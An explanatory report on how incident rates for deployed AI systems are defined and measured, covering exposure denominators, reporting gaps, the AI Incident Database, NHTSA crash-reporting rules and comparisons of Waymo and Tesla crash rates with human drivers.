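# Incident rates for deployed AI: exposure data, definitions and independent checks

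## What an incident rate is and who holds the data behind it

An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use in which they could have happened. Road safety agencies publish crashes per million miles, and drug regulators look at side effects per thousand patients. Most AI systems in public use, including chatbots, hiring software and agents that run commands on a computer, have plenty of incident counts but very few rates. The missing figure is usually the amount of use, which is held by the company that built or runs the system.

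An incident is an event in which an AI system's operation harmed someone or something, or nearly did, under a stated definition. An incident rate is the number of incidents (the numerator) divided by the amount of use (the denominator, or exposure), which may be measured in miles, sessions or hours. If a fleet of driverless cars has 10 crashes in 5 million miles, its rate is 2 crashes per million miles. That number means little alone, so analysts compare it with a benchmark, which for cars is usually the rate of human drivers. If people on the same roads crash 10 times per million miles, dividing 2 by 10 gives a rate ratio of 0.2, which means the fleet has 80% fewer crashes for the same distance. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean the cars crash more often than people do.

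A product with a low incident rate can still harm many people. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that when a chatbot has millions of monthly users, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of them. Someone choosing between two products needs the rate, while a health service planning for the consequences needs to know how many people are affected.

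### From harms that happen to harms on record

The crash example assumed that somebody noticed and wrote down every crash. With most AI systems nobody does, and so a further term comes in: the capture probability, the chance that an incident that happened ends up detected and recorded. The three quantities multiply:

**recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × capture probability**

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this separation, because a raw count mixes all three. It also describes the conditions an incident must meet to reach a public database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognize it as an AI failure. A record must exist, survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope.

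An incident must pass all six of these filters to reach the database, so their effects compound. If each filter passes 70% of the incidents that reach it (an invented figure), about 12% are recorded. If each passes 80%, about 26% are recorded, which more than doubles the count without any additional harm having occurred.

The next example, also with invented numbers, lets all three terms move at once for a chatbot.

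| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| True rate (incidents per million) | 10 | 8 | × 0.8 |
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 1,600 | × 1.6 |
| Capture probability | 10% | 12.5% | × 1.25 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

Recorded incidents doubled while the chatbot became a fifth less dangerous per conversation. An analyst who obtained the exposure figures would calculate one recorded incident per million conversations in both years, and would miss the improvement because reporting had also improved. Even though each conversation was safer, 600 more people were harmed than in the first year.

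*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists four possible explanations for a doubled incident count: the systems fail more often, reporting has improved, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. Better reporting and better detection both raise the capture probability, which is the chance that an incident is recorded.

If the capture probability stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels when the analyst divides one year's rate by the other's, so a trend can be sound even where both rates are far too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they classify trends and leave absolute levels aside. The same holds for a comparison with human drivers, but only if human and robot crashes are equally likely to be recorded.

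### What the AI Incident Database totals can bear

The most cited count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which to include. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, opened an article by writing that AI's potential for harm had "become clearer" and cited the database's rising numbers.

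The rise is 55%, so by the identity, the growth factors for exposure, the true rate and capture probability multiply to 1.55. This is one equation with three unknowns.

Exposure grew. Mengesha and colleagues give weekly ChatGPT users as 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Assuming straight-line growth between those points, the 2025 average was roughly 2.6 times the 2024 average. If all AI use grew at that pace, the same two incident totals would mean that the true rate fell by about 40% if capture held steady, or rose by nearly 20% if capture halved. It is conceivable that capture halved, since journalists favor what is new and are less likely to report the hundredth invented legal citation than the first.

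ChatGPT's user numbers are a poor measure of exposure for this collection. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries that the database gained between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25, and robots, vehicles and other physical systems for 18. Only 11 concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar personal risks. Exposure can be measured in miles for robotaxis and in conversations for chatbots, but no single unit suits every entry, so there is no overall "AI incident rate" for the totals to approximate.

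The collection of incident reports is no steadier. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors sent in things they happened to read. One editor's curiosity can also affect the number of entries. Atherton describes noticing AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then working backward through the local press, which produced a cluster of Kosovo entries. He warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

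Totals for earlier years also keep growing. At least 37 of the 148 entries from that summer are dated 2025, enough to raise the 2025 total by about a tenth after Stanford HAI had published it. At least four are dated 2024. Because the most recent year is always the least complete, the size of the rise depends partly on the month of the count.

A single entry can cover one event or thousands. One records a delivery robot's crash into a Chicago bus shelter, while another records that Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

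Other sources show different trends. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to sort news stories, logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Yet the OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using news coverage as the denominator reverses the apparent trend, but the result reflects what the press covers and is little guide to danger per use. In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. As far as the published results show, the firms were not asked how much more AI they were using.

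So the totals of 233 and 362 are consistent with AI use becoming safer, becoming more dangerous or staying the same. Database counts are still useful as a minimum for the true number of harms, which is how Mengesha and colleagues treat them. The database's editors built it to stop failures from recurring, and a well-described case helps with that more than a total does.

### The unit is a choice

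Even with every incident recorded and full access to the logs, someone has to choose the rate's denominator. Santoro identifies three candidates for medical AI. The smallest unit is the model output, which includes every risk score, flag or prediction, whether or not a clinician looks at it. The next is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is the patient encounter in which any AI system was active.

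An incident rate depends on the unit in its denominator. In a hypothetical hospital, 10,000 patient encounters involve AI, and each produces 100 model outputs and five AI-assisted decisions. The output figure is in line with Santoro's remark that a single stay can trigger hundreds. If 30 patients come to harm, the rate can correctly be given as 30 per million outputs, 600 per million decisions or 3,000 per million encounters.

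The choice of unit matters most when usage patterns shift. If the vendor updates its software to recalculate every risk score twice as often, outputs double and the rate per output halves, though no patient is safer. The rate per encounter stays the same, but it gives an encounter in which AI sorted the paperwork the same weight as one in which AI drove the diagnosis. Santoro thinks the rate per decision could be measured in principle if health records flagged the decisions that AI had informed, but most records do not. He adds that even a clean rate per decision would not show whether the AI caused the harm, since sick patients also have bad outcomes under unassisted care. Determining whether it did requires a comparison group.

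The unit in the denominator also implies who is responsible for harm. Counting incidents per output treats harm as a property of the model. Counting them per decision extends responsibility to the clinician, and counting them per encounter extends it to the hospital that deployed the system.

A count of adopters is a poor substitute for any of these, though surveys can supply it. Santoro gives the example of hiring. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that figure doesn't show how many individual rejections the software influenced, and neither the employers nor the vendors have to disclose that number.

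### Who holds each ingredient

The developer, or the company that deploys the system, normally holds the exposure data, such as sessions, miles and outputs, in its logs. The logs also contain much of what the system did just before a harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls outside visibility into the real-world effects of AI "negligible" for this reason. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of AI developers' transparency dropped from 58 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on what happens after release. But Paeth and colleagues note that logs may miss the relevant events or be lost, and that customers often modify a system in ways its developer cannot see.

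The person harmed, whether a user or someone else, often knows little beyond the harm itself. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision.

Regulators hold the data that the law requires companies to report, which so far is limited. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, require reports only from a handful of developers and only on catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, with no duty to publish. The EU's AI Act reaches further, but only for "serious" incidents, and nobody has a mandate to pool the reports. The rules are stronger for road traffic, where the Standing General Order of the US regulator NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, though not the miles driven. Governments also collect some data on use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected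 Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) cites the US Census Bureau's survey of AI use by businesses, which again counts adopters.

Insurers have data on claims (harms for which someone sought payment) and on the number of policies they wrote. They are therefore one of the few outside parties with some data for both the numerator and the denominator of an incident rate. They also have a financial stake in getting the rate right. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims, which suggests that they do not yet trust any rate enough to base prices on it.

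The press holds the stories, and through them most of what public databases contain.

Often a single company holds the usage logs, searches them for incidents, decides which events meet the definition and judges who was at fault. It controls every term of the identity except the true rate, and it gains if the published rate is low. That is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a company has 100 possible incidents in 10 million sessions, or 10 per million. Its staff set aside 20 because the harm was trivial, then drop a quarter of the remaining 80 because the user had ignored a warning. They also count automated background sessions as use, which raises exposure to 12 million. The published rate is now 5 per million, half the starting figure. There is a respectable reason for each step, but a different team could have defended the opposite choice each time.

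A subtler problem is that the rate depends on how hard a company looks for incidents. A company that looks hard finds more of them, and so publishes a worse rate than a rival that barely looks. Outsiders who see only the two published rates cannot tell whether the lower one comes from a safer product or a less thorough search.

Legal risk adds to the reluctance. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that companies are best placed to catalog AI failures but have strong reasons not to, since a candid written account of a harm could help a plaintiff in court. Many instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor also thinks companies have a reason to report incidents, because the technology is broadly getting safer and reporting is their best way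 to show it. That is plausible, but companies with good numbers have the most reason to publish, so voluntary publication would tend to produce a flattering sample.

The conflict of interest is weaker when the crash count and the mileage come from different sources. If police or insurers count the crashes and the company supplies only the miles, the company can no longer lower its rate by reclassifying a crash, and only the mileage is left to check.

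## What counts as an incident

If police or insurers count the crashes, the company has one less way to influence its rate. Somebody must still decide how bad a crash has to be to count, and that decision can change the rate a lot even when the mileage stays the same. Road safety researchers commonly use five thresholds. From broadest to narrowest, they are any contact that causes damage, a crash reported to police, a crash that injures anyone, a crash that deploys an airbag, and a crash that seriously injures or kills someone. The categories do not nest perfectly, since people are sometimes hurt in crashes that police don't record, but the narrower ones generally contain fewer and worse crashes.

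### One fleet, several answers

In December 2023 the driverless taxi company Waymo (2023) announced results from its first 7.14 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. It reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but only 57% fewer police-reported crashes.

The study behind them, by Waymo employees, is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. Its final version puts the reductions at 80% and 55%. The injury rate had gone from 0.41 to 0.6 per million miles, which over this distance is the difference between three crashes and four. The final version also covers the broadest threshold:

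| What counts as a crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury | 8.8 | 9.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 to 1.20 |
| The same, minus Waymo's lightest contacts | 4.5 | 9.67 | 0.46 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Police-reported | 2.1 | 4.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.78 |
| Any injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.56 |

Waymo's crash rate is statistically indistinguishable from that of human drivers at the broadest threshold, and a fifth of theirs at the narrowest. The second row leaves out contacts that changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which removes about half of Waymo's crashes but leaves the human figure unchanged. This is fair only if the human data never contained such light contacts. Kusano and colleagues do not know whether it did, and they call the any-damage comparison inconclusive.

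The ratio may fall as the threshold narrows because driverless cars prevent bad crashes better than light ones, particularly since in many of Waymo's crashes someone else hit a stopped car. The human data may also miss more of the light crashes than of the serious ones. Both probably contribute, but the table cannot separate their effects.

The 2023 study had too few miles for the two narrowest thresholds. By June 2026 the fleet had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, and Waymo now reports on its safety data page 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The 82% airbag figure in Waymo's headline results counts airbags deployed in any vehicle involved. If only the Waymo's own airbags count, the reduction is 95%, because in roughly five out of six of these crashes the airbags deployed only in another vehicle.

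Some analysts classify a crash as serious if a vehicle is towed. This works poorly for robotaxis because an operator will tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the only damage is to a sensor cover. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined 2,450 federally reported crashes of automated vehicles. When a severe crash was defined as one with an evident injury, an airbag deployment or any tow, 43% qualified. The share fell to 16% when only tows of the other vehicle counted, and to 13% when no tows counted.

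### What companies must report to NHTSA

Waymo's crash counts come from reports under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for instance if it brakes abruptly and two vehicles behind it collide. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison with human drivers because police data do not list vehicles that made no contact.

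The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving at least under some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a person must keep watching the road. In both cases, a crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (June 2025) kept this window from the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) but changed the reporting thresholds.

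| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | Every crash with any damage, injury or death | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, tow-away, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Otherwise only property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or lesser damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Level 2 assistance | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, tow-away, or any involvement of a vulnerable road user | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a struck vulnerable road user |

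For robotaxis, the new order mainly drops reports of low-damage collisions in which another vehicle hits the automated one. By its wording, it also drops some minor injuries. Suppose a car rear-ends a robotaxi and does $600 of damage, and the passenger has a sore neck but does not go to the hospital. The old order required a report of this crash, but the new one does not. Waymo's data page still describes every alleged injury as reportable. There may be few such cases, and a company can report them anyway, but any that are left out will lower the reported injury rate even though trips are no safer.

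The order no longer requires a report for a Level 2 car when the only qualifying outcome is a tow, a change the consumer organization Consumer Reports objected to. For these cars, it also no longer covers a crash in which the driver swerves around a pedestrian and hits a pole, if nobody goes to the hospital and no airbag deploys.

NHTSA says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the changes were meant to cut paperwork and focus on the reports that had been most useful in its safety reviews. That is sensible for an agency looking for defects, which needs leads more than a consistent series. But counts of reported crashes from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that records can serve the purpose for which a regulator collects them and still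 be unfit for comparing systems.

### Tesla's five-second rule

Tesla uses a different definition for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In its main crash category, it counts a crash against the system if the system was active within five seconds of the crash and an airbag or similar restraint deployed.

At 60 mph a car covers 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, the crash counts under NHTSA's 30-second window but not under Tesla's five-second one. Neither cutoff is obviously right. The longer window includes crashes that drivers caused themselves after taking over, while the shorter one can miss a crash in which the software steered into danger and the driver took over but failed to avoid it.

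The restraint condition probably excludes more crashes than the time window. A car can badly injure a pedestrian without stopping hard enough to set off its airbags. NHTSA's order covers that crash even for Level 2 cars, but Tesla's rule leaves it out.

The human crash rate also has to use the same threshold. For its US average, Tesla uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and it counts every vehicle involved, including those that drove away. This threshold is looser than a deployed restraint, so it raises the human rate and makes Tesla look better, although leaving out crashes that were never reported to police lowers the human rate. Tesla acknowledges such limitations and puts more weight on a comparison with manually driven Teslas. The same telemetry records both groups, so the threshold is the same, but the published rates have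 other problems, which a later section covers.

### Crashes that nobody records

NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Operators of driverless fleets record nearly every crash, because the cars have sensors on all sides and the operators must report even small collisions. In 2023, only 21% of the crashes that Waymo had reported to NHTSA had a police report. Comparing police-reported human crashes with operator-reported driverless crashes therefore counts a much larger share of the driverless ones.

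The correction is a division:

**true rate = recorded rate ÷ (1 − unreported share)**

Police records in Waymo's three cities gave a human injury-crash rate of 1.92 per million miles. Dividing that by 0.68 gives about 2.8, the benchmark in the table above. Without this correction, Waymo's rate ratio would be 0.29, a 71% reduction instead of 80%, so Waymo's rate is well below the human rate either way.

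Correcting for unreported crashes matters far more when the damage is minor. If 60% of crashes go unreported, the actual rate is 2.5 times the recorded rate. An older study that Kusano and colleagues discuss put the unreported share at 84%, which would make the actual rate more than six times the recorded one. Waymo's own data page gives 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same NHTSA research both times. Researchers can avoid police records by putting cameras and sensors in ordinary cars, but these also record curb strikes that cause no damage. One such study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco found 64.9 crashes per million miles, six times the corrected police figure for the city.

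Comparisons of crash rates can mislead when the two rates count different kinds of crashes. Waymo's San Francisco fleet had 16.5 crashes of any severity per million miles, while the national rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers was 4.1. Comparing those two rates makes the cars look four times as dangerous as people. Kusano and colleagues attribute a result of this kind in a 2024 paper by Cummings to this mismatch. The ratio is 1.57, with a confidence interval that just includes 1, when the human rate is San Francisco's own, corrected for unreported crashes. It is 0.29 when only police-reported crashes are counted for both Waymo and human drivers, though that figure rests on three Waymo crashes.

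Often nobody knows the unreported share, and then the honest result is a range. If both sides may miss crashes, the formula becomes:

**true ratio = recorded ratio × (1 − human unreported share) ÷ (1 − fleet unreported share)**

The table applies this to the injury crashes from the 7.14 million miles. The 32% is NHTSA's estimate, and the other shares are assumptions.

| Human injury crashes unreported | Ratio if the fleet records all of its own | Ratio if the fleet misses 10% |
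|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 32% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.16 |

If all of these assumptions are possible, the ratio lies between 0.15 and 0.32, before allowing for the small number of crashes. The formula can also show what share of its own crashes the fleet would have to miss before its advantage disappeared. With NHTSA's 32% for humans, Waymo would have to miss about 80% of its own injury crashes to be no better than human drivers. That is very hard to believe of cars covered in cameras. For crashes with any damage, where the ratio is 0.91, missing 9% would be enough.

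These ranges need an outside limit on the unreported share, because without one a recorded count gives only a minimum. NHTSA's researchers got their limit by combining police data with insurance claims and a national telephone survey. Their limit is national, however, and Kusano and colleagues found signs that California differs, because its police records contain unusually few damage-only crashes relative to injury crashes.

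Carmakers also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. A company must report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, and NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. According to Consumer Reports (2026), federal investigators found that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise assistance system from a social media post two weeks afterward, and of another when the investigators contacted it a month afterward. If a company can miss deaths in this way, its count of lesser crashes is unlikely to be complete. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to look for crashes wherever they have the technical means to do so.

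### Danger without a collision

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

An event is a crash under the Standing General Order only if it involves a physical impact, so these events are not in the federal count. They are not in Waymo's published crash rates either. A fleet could drive into road closures every week without raising its crash rate, as long as it hit nothing. These events were still incidents because they nearly caused harm, and California considered them serious enough to act on. NHTSA also states in its order that it may investigate incidents that are not crashes.

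If near misses count as incidents, an operator's rate has no human benchmark, because nobody records how often human drivers enter a closure and leave unharmed. The operator could still track how many closures its vehicles enter per thousand they encounter, which would show whether a software fix had worked.

For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California reported their test miles and their disengagements, which are roughly the occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. A disengagement does not have to involve a crash. People used the numbers to rank companies, but Lin and colleagues note that the state never intended that use, and that a company's rate depended partly on the routes and testing strategy it chose.

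### One event or many

Several cars entered the closure. If the same software gap caused every entry, an engineer might log one failure, but a worker behind the cones would have faced several cars. Counting failures and counting cars are both reasonable, and they give different rates.

Crash counts also depend on what counts as an incident. Jang started with 3,773 federal filings on automated vehicles and ended up with 2,668 distinct crashes. Jang removed 437 filings that were other versions of a report already in the file, 363 that were further reports of the same crash, and 305 that were out of scope, mostly because the crashes had happened in parking lots. Counting rows in the original file would have overstated the number of crashes by about 40%.

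Even with a clean list, analysts must choose whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose human drivers have 100 two-car crashes while covering a total of 20 million miles. Their rate is 5 crashes per million miles, or 10 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the matching human figure is 10. Comparing the fleet's rate with 5 instead would double its rate ratio. Kusano and colleagues therefore count crashed vehicles for both the fleet and human drivers.

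When software serves many people at once, a single event can harm thousands of them, as with the one database entry that covers Discord's thousands of mistaken bans. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 10 million sessions in a year. It makes 40 separate errors that each harm one person, and one faulty update harms 5,000 more. Its rate is 4.1 events, or 504 people harmed, per million sessions. If the company then halves the isolated errors but ships another equally harmful update, the event rate falls by almost half, while the number of people harmed falls by 0.4%.

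## Who is counted as at fault

A complete list of crashes doesn't show who caused them. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car dragged her and probably made her injuries worse, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. The car was involved in the crash and caused part of the harm, and Cruise's legal liability to her was a separate question. An analyst could base an incident rate on involvement, on contribution to the harm or on legal liability.

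An involvement rate counts every incident the system was part of, whoever caused it. A causation rate counts only incidents the system mainly caused, so someone has to judge the cause of each incident. A liability rate counts incidents for which the operator was legally or financially responsible, and analysts usually estimate it from insurance claims. Causation and liability rates can differ. When a passenger opens a robotaxi's door into a passing cyclist, the software has made no driving error, but the cyclist may still sue the operator. A cyclist sued Waymo over such a crash in June 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

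### An improvement from nothing

Each of the three rates is valid if the human benchmark uses the same one. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives exactly as well as people do. The fleet and a group of human drivers each cover 10 million miles and have 40 crashes. Every crash is between two cars, with one party at fault, and each group causes 20 of its 40 crashes.

| What the analyst counts | Fleet | Human drivers | Rate ratio |
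|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on both sides | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| At-fault crashes on both sides | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| At-fault crashes for the fleet, all crashes for humans | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |

The mismatched comparison gives the fleet 50% fewer crashes, though it is no safer. In general:

**mismatched ratio = involvement ratio × share of its own crashes that the fleet caused**

The effect is larger for a fleet that rarely causes the crashes it is in. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 64 that a reasonable person would have reported to police. They judged Waymo the primary contributor in 5, possibly in another 5, and not in the other 54. Counting all 64, Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, a 68% reduction. Counting only the 5 to 10 crashes in which Waymo was or may have been the primary contributor, but still comparing them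 with every human crash, would give a reduction of 95% to 98%.

Some of that extra reduction would be real. The study did not code fault for human drivers, but if we assume that they cause about half of the crashes they are in, the reduction in crashes caused would be 90% to 95% for Waymo, which is still larger than its reduction in crash involvement.

The share of a fleet's crashes that it caused is a poor substitute for a rate, because it doesn't account for miles driven. By the same coding, Cruise was or may have been the primary contributor in 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. These shares are fairly close, but they would be just as close if one fleet crashed five times as often per mile.

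### What liability claims can show

Waymo does not publish fault judgements for its crashes. It explains on its data page that fault is a legal determination, and refers readers to insurance claims instead. A person who believes a driver damaged their car or injured them can claim against the driver's liability insurance, and can do much the same when the driver is software, so the operator does not decide whether a claim arises.

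Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) covers 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo did the research with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. The human baseline came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against cars from 2018–2021 |
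|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The last column compares Waymo with people driving newer cars, many of which brake automatically in an emergency. Waymo's advantage hardly shrinks, so it does not come mainly from being compared with people in older cars. The study also counts claims on both sides, which avoids the mismatch in the worked example.

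The injury result is based on only two injury claims, both still open when Waymo announced it. A third claim would have changed the reduction from 92% to 88%, so the broad finding is more reliable than the exact figure.

Waymo reasonably calls claims "a proxy for at-fault collisions", but it goes too far in saying that the study gives robust evidence that it "had no responsibility in the vast majority of the collisions". A driver with a scratched bumper may not bother to claim. A driver who knows that a robotaxi filmed the whole crash may drop a weak claim that would have been worth trying against a person with no recording. On the other hand, a large company may attract claims that nobody would bring against an ordinary motorist. The claim counts alone can't show how much these effects matter or whether they cancel.

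The study is also not fully independent of Waymo. An earlier version, published in *Heliyon*, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims. Three of its six authors also wrote Waymo's crash-rate study of 7.14 million miles. However, the data on human drivers comes from Swiss Re, and the people who file claims are also outside Waymo.

The claims results in the 25-million-mile study cover less than a tenth of the miles that Waymo's driverless cars had driven by June 2026. Waymo's data page still lists the study as under peer review, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance paper from that month, still relies on it.

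### Crash types instead of verdicts

The geometry of a crash can provide some of what people want from a judgement of fault. In a rear-end collision, the damage normally shows which car ran into the other. In a single-vehicle crash, the collision involves no other driver to blame. An analyst can compare such crashes type by type without deciding who was careless.

Waymo's data page does this for its injury crashes through June 2026. The expected figures are how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

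| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

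Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but roughly half of Waymo's. The simplest explanation is that Waymo's software almost never runs into the car ahead but can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers would be in each position about equally often, or around 85 times each out of 169. If Waymo's cars never struck the car ahead but were struck as often as human drivers are, they would have about 85 such crashes, close to the actual 88.

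Two studies that separate striking from being struck support this reading. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% below the human rate, while its rate of being rear-ended was 40% below. The second estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so it is consistent with no difference. Jang compared the two roles across all driverless operators and found about one crash in which the automated car struck for every eight in which it was struck, whereas the ratio among human drivers is one to one.

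Jang's method, called quasi-induced exposure, needs no mileage data because it uses how often a car is struck as a measure of how much it is on the road. The method fails if the car's own driving makes others more likely to hit it, for instance by braking abruptly. A fleet that was rear-ended twice as often because of how it drove would halve its ratio of striking to struck, even if it struck other cars just as often. Jang looks for signs of this and finds none, since automated cars were stationary less often than human-driven cars when they were rear-ended (52% of the time, against 65%). But this check would miss cars hit while still braking, because they are not stationary.

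Hard braking therefore remains a possible part of the explanation. In a Phoenix crash that Understanding AI describes, a Waymo braked for a cat, and several cars behind ran into it and each other. Most people would blame the following drivers for leaving too little room, though a car that had detected the cat sooner might have stopped gently. ScienceBlog reports that in a Waymo study that ran through January 2025, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind slightly more often than the human benchmark in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues judged an automated car the primary contributor in about 13% of the more serious front-to-rear crashes they reviewed, although it was the striking car in only 6%, so they evidently thought a car could be hit from behind and still be mainly responsible.

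The way injuries are recorded could also make the front-to-rear reduction look too small. Waymo's count includes alleged minor injuries, and people may complain of a sore neck after a robotaxi is rear-ended when they would not after an ordinary crash. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the front-to-rear reduction is also smaller among crashes that deploy an airbag, with 34 front-to-rear crashes against 57 expected, compared with 12 against 241 expected at intersections.

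If human drivers cause about half of their intersection crashes, a fleet that eliminated only its own mistakes would still have some 200 injury crashes at intersections, but Waymo had 15. Unless its cars face much easier intersections than people do, they are also avoiding most of the crashes that other drivers would have caused. A count of at-fault crashes would miss this, which is a good reason to keep an involvement rate even where fault is clear.

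### Who writes the account

Crash type is less useful for determining fault when two moving cars collide, so analysts rely on the narrative, a short description in the federal report. The company that operates the automated car writes this description. Teoh and colleagues had three people read each narrative and required at least two to agree, which guards against one reader's bias but not against bias in the narrative itself.

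Understanding AI relied on the same kind of text when it reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes from February to August 2025. Four involved no driving error. A wheel came off one car, and in the other three a passenger opened a door into a cyclist or scooter rider. Of the other 41, the newsletter judged 37 to be mostly or entirely the fault of others. In 24 of the 45, the Waymo was not moving, which leaves little room for a slanted account. The remaining verdicts depend more on Waymo's description of who had the right of way and how suddenly someone appeared.

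Jang's study suggests that an operator's wording can affect which vehicle is recorded as striking the other. Jang had an AI model read the narratives and identify the striking vehicle, with instructions to go by physical contact and ignore blame, then checked its answers against separate report fields that list where each vehicle was hit. The fields showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them. Jang concludes that the model had drifted toward the operators' framing. Some of the disagreement may come from the contact fields, since a car with a damaged front may have been cut off. Narratives also omit details. In 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative didn't mention the airbag and the model classed the crash as too minor to report to police.

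Even a slanted narrative is more useful than none. Teoh and colleagues found that operators had redacted something in nearly every narrative, and in some cases the entire text. In early 2026 Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every robotaxi narrative in full, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*. Tesla said the narratives contained "confidential business information", a ground that the federal rules allow, and did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about the practice. The operators Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro were publishing detailed accounts at the time.

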